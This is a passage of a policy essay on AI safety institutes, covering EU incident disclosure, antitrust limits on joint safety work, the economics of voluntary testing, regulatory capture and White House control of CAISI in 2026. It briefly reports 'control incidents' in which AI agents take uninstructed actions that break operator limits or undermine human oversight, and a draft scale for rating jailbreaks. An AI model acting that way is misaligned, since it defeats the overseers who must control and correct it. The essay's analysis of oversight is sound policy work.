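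A company lawyer could easily conclude from this that disclosure is dangerous. Both companies had also given the EU AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and followed up with formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

But the evidence that the Commission is punishing candour is weak. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying that the first formal requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission would also have had an obvious reason to investigate break-ins at four organisations if the victims had told it about them.

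The EU AI Act may not apply to the incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, it can fine both companies.

The next company to have an incident will look closely at the size of any penalty. Suppose a regulator would fine a company €10 million for an incident it reports and €30 million for a hidden one that the regulator discovers. Hiding is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below one in three. These figures are invented, but the problem is real for incidents inside a laboratory that have no outside victim to report them.

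Aviation regulators have faced the same problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The Commission could offer AI developers a similar waiver for near misses and still investigate cases that harmed someone.

### When rivals meet to agree on safety

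After the export controls, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale requires competitors to meet, but it could stop a government from treating a minor bypass as an emergency.

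American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared scale for rating jailbreaks would probably pass. An agreement among companies to hold back every model above a certain score is riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Even a meeting about safety can create legal trouble if someone starts discussing prices or launch dates.

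The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, instead of the usual triple damages. Developers that build a test for biological risk together could use this route, but a public notice would name them.

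The Act is not an immunity. The government can still sue, and so can a competitor. It also excludes several kinds of conduct from the protection:

- exchanging information on prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't reasonably require;
- most agreements that restrict how the partners market or distribute their products;
- most restrictions on the partners' other research.

An agreement to delay releases or slow research would therefore probably fall outside the Act. In Gan's model of competing developers, a shared limit on research cut the risk most.

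Since 2004 the Act has also protected standards bodies that are open and balanced and that work by consensus. The protection covers the body but not the companies whose employees sit on its committees. The six signatories of the White House accord would have trouble qualifying as a body of this kind.

An official's informal approval doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity for a price-fixing scheme even if government employees had known of it and tacitly approved. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs or foreign authorities. A full exemption would require a statute.

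### A test that society wants and the company declines

These gains and costs can lead a sensible company to refuse a worthwhile test, as an example with invented figures shows. The test has a 10% chance of causing a two-week delay, and each week of delay costs the company $20 million. It also takes $1 million of staff time and adds $0.5 million in expected losses from leaks. In return, it cuts the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. Such a failure would cost the company $400 million and everyone else $1.6 billion.

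| Item | Calculation | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected delay | 10% × 2 weeks × $20 million | −4.0 |
| Staff time | | −1.0 |
| Expected leak losses | | −0.5 |
| Company's gain from lower risk | 1% × $400 million | +4.0 |
| **Result for the company** | | **−1.5** |
| Others' gain from lower risk | 1% × $1.6 billion | +16.0 |
| **Result for everyone together** | | **+14.5** |

The company would pay $5.5 million for something worth $4 million to it, so it declines. Society as a whole loses $14.5 million as a result.

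Fairly small changes would reverse this result. If the institute worked faster and cut the chance of delay from 10% to 5%, the company would have a net gain of $0.5 million. Courts could have the same effect by making the company pay for about a tenth of the harm to others. A government could contribute a little over $1.5 million towards the cost, or a large customer could insist on the test. If the law required every competitor to take the same test, a delay would probably cost the company less, since fewer customers would leave for a rival.

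The result depends most on the reduction in risk, which is also the hardest figure to know. With the other figures fixed, the company accepts the test only if it cuts the chance of failure by at least 1.375 percentage points, while the test is worth its cost to society only if the cut is at least 0.275 points. The published evidence shows that institutes find faults, but nobody has measured how much their tests reduce the chance of a disaster.

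*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) finds a similar gap between private and common interests in a model of two developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips safety work moves *s* times as fast but loses everything if a disaster happens, which has probability *p*. The two developers together are better off doing safety work when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but developers who copy whatever has been most successful tend to do it only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, both tend to skip it when *p* is between about 33% and 78%, even though both would be better off doing it.

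Punishing every developer that skips safety work would fix this but also discourage risks worth taking. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and punish only those who break the promise. Developers who promise also stop being careful when their rival refuses to promise. This arrangement produced better results in the model. Most testing agreements with institutes lack the punishment, so they offer only part of the remedy. The model counts only the developers' own losses. If a disaster also harms other people, as in the table, private choices go wrong over a wider range.

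### Large developers, start-ups and companies that only deploy models

| | Large developer | Start-up that builds models | Company that only deploys models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gain | Expert attacks on its safeguards; early influence on policy | Published methods it can reuse | Test results that help it choose a supplier |
| Main cost | Delay and exposure of secrets | Engineers' time | Losing a model after a dispute it has no part in |
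| Most practical channel | Its own testing agreement | The NIST AI Consortium or public comment | Public comment and contracts with suppliers |

A large developer has the most to lose from both a delay and a failure. It can spread the cost of a government liaison team over many models and is more likely to get an institute's attention.

A start-up has less incentive to take part. Suppose it is worth $100 million and its model could cause the same failure as in the table. It can't lose more than it has, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth at most $1 million to it. Staff time and leaks still cost $1.5 million, so it would decline even if the test never caused a delay, although other people would benefit at least as much as before. Free help from the institute would therefore do more for a start-up than a faster timetable.

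A company that only deploys models has no weights to leak, but it depends on relationships it can't control. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its customers lost access to the model the same evening. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check the nationality of AI users.

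The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk affected customers less than the headlines suggested. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects, Fortune (2026) reported. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models. A smaller company can get some of the same protection by testing a second model in advance and asking its supplier to notify it of any government restrictions on the model it already uses.

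## Does close cooperation with companies compromise an institute?

An institute that gets its models, much of its information and many of its recruits from a few companies has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them. Nobody has shown that companies have captured the British or American institute. The most serious interference on record came from the White House in 2026, and it is unclear whether any company wanted it.

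### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the original theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry has a few members with a lot at stake, while most voters have too little at stake to study the subject. The industry can therefore offer politicians votes and money in return for subsidies, barriers to newcomers or help keeping prices up. One of his examples was 1930s truck weight limits, which tended to be stricter in American states where trucks competed more closely with railways.

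This theory fits AI safety institutes poorly because most of them don't grant licences or set prices. A captured institute would be more likely to choose easy tests, delay or soften embarrassing findings, or write guidance that matches what its partners already do.

An honest institute might do any of these things for other reasons, so proof of capture has to go further. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which Daniel Carpenter and David Moss edited, Carpenter proposed a test with three parts. Anyone alleging capture has to:

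- define the public interest clearly enough for others to dispute the definition;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm.

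NIST's guidance on misuse shows how hard it is to prove capture. NIST dropped its advice to define an unacceptable level of risk, and a critic could reasonably argue that this hurt the public and helped developers. That is a good reason to ask NIST for an explanation, but it doesn't prove capture, because nobody has shown that a developer asked for the change.

### How companies could gain a hold over an institute

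A company's most obvious leverage over an institute is access to its models. CAISI had testing agreements with only five developers in May 2026, so losing even one would leave a large gap. Without threatening to leave, a company can deliver its next model a week late or answer fewer questions, and the testers will struggle to tell whether it is resentful or just busy. Companies need the institutes too, though. Since the government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, an American developer may have more to fear from falling out with the government than CAISI has from losing a partner.

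An institute also relies on companies to explain their models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to the expertise of the firms they regulate, even without corruption. It adds that pressure could come not only from AI developers but also from lawyers, media companies and many other established groups whose incomes AI threatens. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which AI meets: fast technical change, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

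Staff move between institutes and companies. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. Institutes can hardly avoid hiring from companies, since few people elsewhere have worked on frontier models.

Officials may go easy on a company they hope to work for. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had tended to pursue cases more aggressively, perhaps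 to show their ability, although there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. AI testers may have more in common with these lawyers than with patent examiners, because finding a serious flaw in a famous model is good publicity for a tester. Nobody seems to have studied this at an AI safety institute.

Shared assumptions are harder to detect. Institute testers and company safety researchers often have the same training, attend the same conferences and worry about the same catastrophes. They may therefore agree, without any lobbying, that testing whether a model can help make biological weapons matters more than testing it for discrimination. They may also be right, so agreement alone is weak evidence of capture.

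Governments can also put pressure on their own institutes for a company's sake. The memorandum that Britain's technology secretary signed with Google DeepMind in 2025 covered safety research with UK AISI and the use of the company's AI in public services. A minister who has just announced such a partnership will not welcome a finding from the institute that the partner's latest model is dangerous.

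### What studies of AI policy have found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with people at British or EU organisations. No interviewee worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

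| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Managing information: withholding it or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
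| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A technical institute can answer a company on these details better than a congressional office can, but it may also leave the company to decide questions that have no technical answer, such as how much risk is acceptable.

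The interviews also show why Carpenter's test is hard to apply to AI. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the experts agreed much less on the other goals, which included innovation, fairness and legal certainty. An institute that withholds a dangerous jailbreak may improve security but reduce transparency, and people who rank those goals differently will disagree about whether the public lost.

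Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they asked only about harmful industry influence on American policy. Their counts show what worried these experts, not how often each tactic worked. The American institute was only a few months old at the time of the interviews, so the study is better evidence about lobbying in Washington than about the institutes.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common involved narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and breaches or disputed readings of laws on privacy, copyright, labour and competition.

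This is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but a count of press reports partly measures what journalists chose to cover. Arguing against a rule is also not capture unless it changes policy in the company's favour and against the public interest. By Carpenter's standard, many of the 249 cases would be attempts at capture or warning signs of it. Birhane and colleagues want a clear separation between public and private interests, with binding rules for contact between governments and industry. A strict separation would rule out much of what this kind of institute does, including joint research and tests designed with a developer's help.

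### Does voluntary testing put off a law?

Critics of voluntary cooperation worry that it makes a law seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), explains how this can happen. Citizens need time and money to organise support for a law. If companies voluntarily do part of what the law would require, the remaining benefit may not be worth the effort. Everyone can be better off because they avoid the expense and effort of a political fight, but the companies do less than a law would have required.

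OpenAI's March 2025 proposal was close to this, since it offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws. Britain's experience also fits. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, its AI minister was still defending voluntary testing, though without ruling out a law. But the government also wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington, so it might have delayed even if UK AISI had never tested a model.

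Supporters reply that legislators can't write a sensible testing law until someone knows how to test. Wei and colleagues also recommend building technical expertise in government, but to help officials resist capture. They mention fully funding NIST as one way to reduce the government's reliance on industry's expertise. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both proposing compulsory federal testing, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to do it. Such a proposal is easier to make when a government body has already completed more than 40 evaluations.

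The reply is convincing only if the institute's knowledge reaches the people who write laws. Companies and officials with the right clearance can learn from a confidential test, but legislators who never see the results know little more than they did before. This is why the American institute's trouble with publishing in 2026 matters so much.

### What happened at the American institute in 2026

In April, the government removed the centre's new director after four days. The director, Collin Burns, was a researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote that many people believed the reason was the administration's hostility to Anthropic, but he offered no proof (Khanna, 2026). If they are right, the dismissal had little to do with preventing conflicts of interest. The usual remedy for those is to keep an official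 away from decisions about a former employer.

Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed in October.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre amid national security concerns. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

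Budd also noted that the June executive order on early access lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's classified assessments of a model's hacking ability with AI developers and researchers. A developer could therefore submit a model for assessment and not learn everything the government found.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, then became acting director as well. Khanna's letter to Lutnick describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one place and, in a question citing press reports, as an ousting in another.

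In the letter, dated 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the two departures, the blocking of model assessments and the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements with companies. He also cited press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included results on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, and asked about the omission. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models for both and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September.

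On 12 October Reuters reported the plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official had told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

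### What the centre has published since

NIST lists five releases from the centre since the reported halt in June, so the Associated Press's report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model |
| July | Joint test with UK AISI of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model |
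| Between mid-August and mid-October | Evaluation of GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model |
| 16 October | Guidance on incidents during training and testing |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift |

All three evaluations concern Chinese models, but American developers' models were largely missing from the list before June too. The latest evaluation on the list devoted to an American model is the joint report on OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. The order may therefore have confirmed an existing practice, or it may have blocked reports that would have ended it. Khanna doesn't specify in the letter which models the blocked reports covered.

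Some of the new work is candid. NIST concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other open Chinese models it had tested, and an official trying to make Chinese technology look bad would be unlikely to invent that finding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had a British co-author, and a joint report is probably harder for one government to suppress.

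The October guidance is also demanding for American companies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including telling the government about incidents and sharing information publicly. It covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits or undermine human oversight. Several leading developers had disclosed incidents of roughly this kind that summer. An institute trying to protect its partners from embarrassment would probably not have advised them to publish more.

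NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the November draft after the Associated Press story, so the new reporting arrangement has not stopped the centre from issuing technical guidance either. The guidance explains how to test models, but the public still lacks test results for the American models that most people use.

### Politicians or companies?

Critics quoted in ABC News feared that the White House might change or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. This kind of capture is possible, but it would happen through the president's office rather than the institute. Presidents can also want to suppress a report for their own reasons, and the remedy depends on whether industry or the president is behind the suppression.

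The evidence for political control is fairly strong. It includes two directors in about four months, a reported order to stop publishing, and a plan to have senior staff answer to the White House. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, but members of both parties took it seriously enough to write letters.

So far there is no evidence that companies intended or caused any of this, and Carpenter's test requires evidence of both. OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support in the same period. If the administration removed Burns because of his links to Anthropic, it was acting against a leading developer. The missing results on Chinese censorship are also hard to explain as a favour to industry, because American companies would have been glad to see them published. The silence on American models could reflect a wish to keep weaknesses secret from adversaries,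 confidentiality terms in the testing agreements, or a wish to protect American exports.

The arrangement may also be a smaller change than the word "independence" suggests, because CAISSI was already part of a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, and no law protects its director. An institute can evidently be close to the head of government and still publish unflattering findings. UK AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026, and two months later it published an unflattering report on OpenAI's newest model.

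Some people argue that the move could help the centre, because closeness to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. Kratsios seems a plausible ally, since he told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Officials working beside the president's advisers could also warn them about a dangerous model sooner than through the Commerce Department. More money is less certain, because Congress sets the budget, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

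The change makes it harder for companies to separate a test result from politics. Anthropic faced a contract dispute, a supply-chain designation and export controls in the same year as its safety tests. A developer in that position may wonder who will read its answers, and so be less frank with CAISI's testers.

### When an institute embarrasses a partner

The clearest evidence of independence comes from Britain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra left out an unflattering comparison with earlier OpenAI models, and UK AISI published it in September 2026. It did so even though OpenAI had contributed to the institute's fund for alignment research and the institute needed future access from the company. UK AISI also named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it disclosed its own testing incident that summer, which did some harm to its own reputation.

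These are only a few cases, and outsiders can't know how many critical reports an institute decided not to publish. For years UK AISI published most of its results without naming the models, which spared every partner public criticism over those results.

Its rules allow either choice. In a 2024 policy paper on its approach to evaluations, the institute planned to publish a selected part of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. That commits it to publishing something, but a promise to publish a "selected part" is hard to enforce. A firm rule would specify which results it must publish, by when, and whether a company may object.

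Britain has been somewhat clearer about conflicts of interest. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that grew into UK AISI, he agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. Civil servants who leave may also need permission to take certain outside jobs, and the rules are strictest for the most senior. These measures cover investments and new employers, but not the assumptions shared by people who have spent their careers in the same small field.

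### Which remedy fits which problem

**A legal right of access** would address an institute's fear of losing access to a developer's next model. The EU AI Office has had this right since August 2026, so a developer can no longer punish it for a critical finding by refusing to cooperate. But a company can still do the minimum the law requires, for example by handing over the model without making available the engineer who knows how to get the best performance from it.

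**Secure funding** would help the institute find such things out for itself. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, ten times its present budget. Funding that Congress commits for several years would also make it harder to punish the centre for an unwelcome report, though it would not have saved Burns's job.

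An institute could also raise money through industry fees, but American drug regulation shows the risk. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which in return agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency's staff disputed the analysis. An AI institute that took fees in return for fast reviews could face the same pressure to finish on time, especially if the law let a developer release its model whenever a review ran late.

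**Publication rules** are the only remedy here that works against both companies and politicians. A law could require a public summary within, say, 30 days of a model's release. The developer could correct errors and ask for trade secrets to be removed, but could not veto the summary. Officials who withheld something for security reasons would have to record why and show the full report to the responsible committees in Congress. Under such a law, Khanna and Budd would not have had to learn from newspapers that reports were missing.

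**Limits on job moves** already exist in American law. Former federal officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or case that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Officials negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect it. None of these rules prevents a tester from joining a developer next month to do research. A ban on such moves would put off the people institutes most need to hire. An academic told Wei and colleagues that conflict-of-interest reviews are less rigorous for AI because ethics offices don't know the industry well. Training those offices and paying testers more would harm recruitment less than a ban.

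In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed **tripartism**, which gives a seat to a public interest group from outside government and industry. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same power to take a company to court. This would make it hard for the regulator to make a quiet deal. Companies might try to win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the seat.

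An institute without enforcement powers has no court cases to share, but it could still offer information and a place in the discussion. The group's representative would need a security clearance and would have to keep trade secrets. Choosing the group would be difficult, because a group worried about biological weapons and one worried about discrimination would ask for different tests. But that disagreement could be useful, since few other remedies challenge assumptions that testers and developers share. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted measures could do little about this kind of influence.

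**An independent clearinghouse** would take the choice of tester away from companies. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal body funded by fees from developers who opt in. The body would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so an auditor would no longer need to please a developer to get its next job.

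*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that supports this part of the plan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI auditing is harder because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous, so a second auditor can't simply repeat the first one's measurement.

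Private auditors may also lack the classified knowledge needed for some weapons tests, so the clearinghouse could not fully replace CAISSI. Because joining is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out unless a law or a large customer requires it to join.

Political control also remains a problem. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the testing. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the White House could put the same pressure on it as on CAISI. Officials would have less room to interfere with a random draw of auditors than with a decision on whether to publish a report, but they could still remove an inconvenient auditor from the list.
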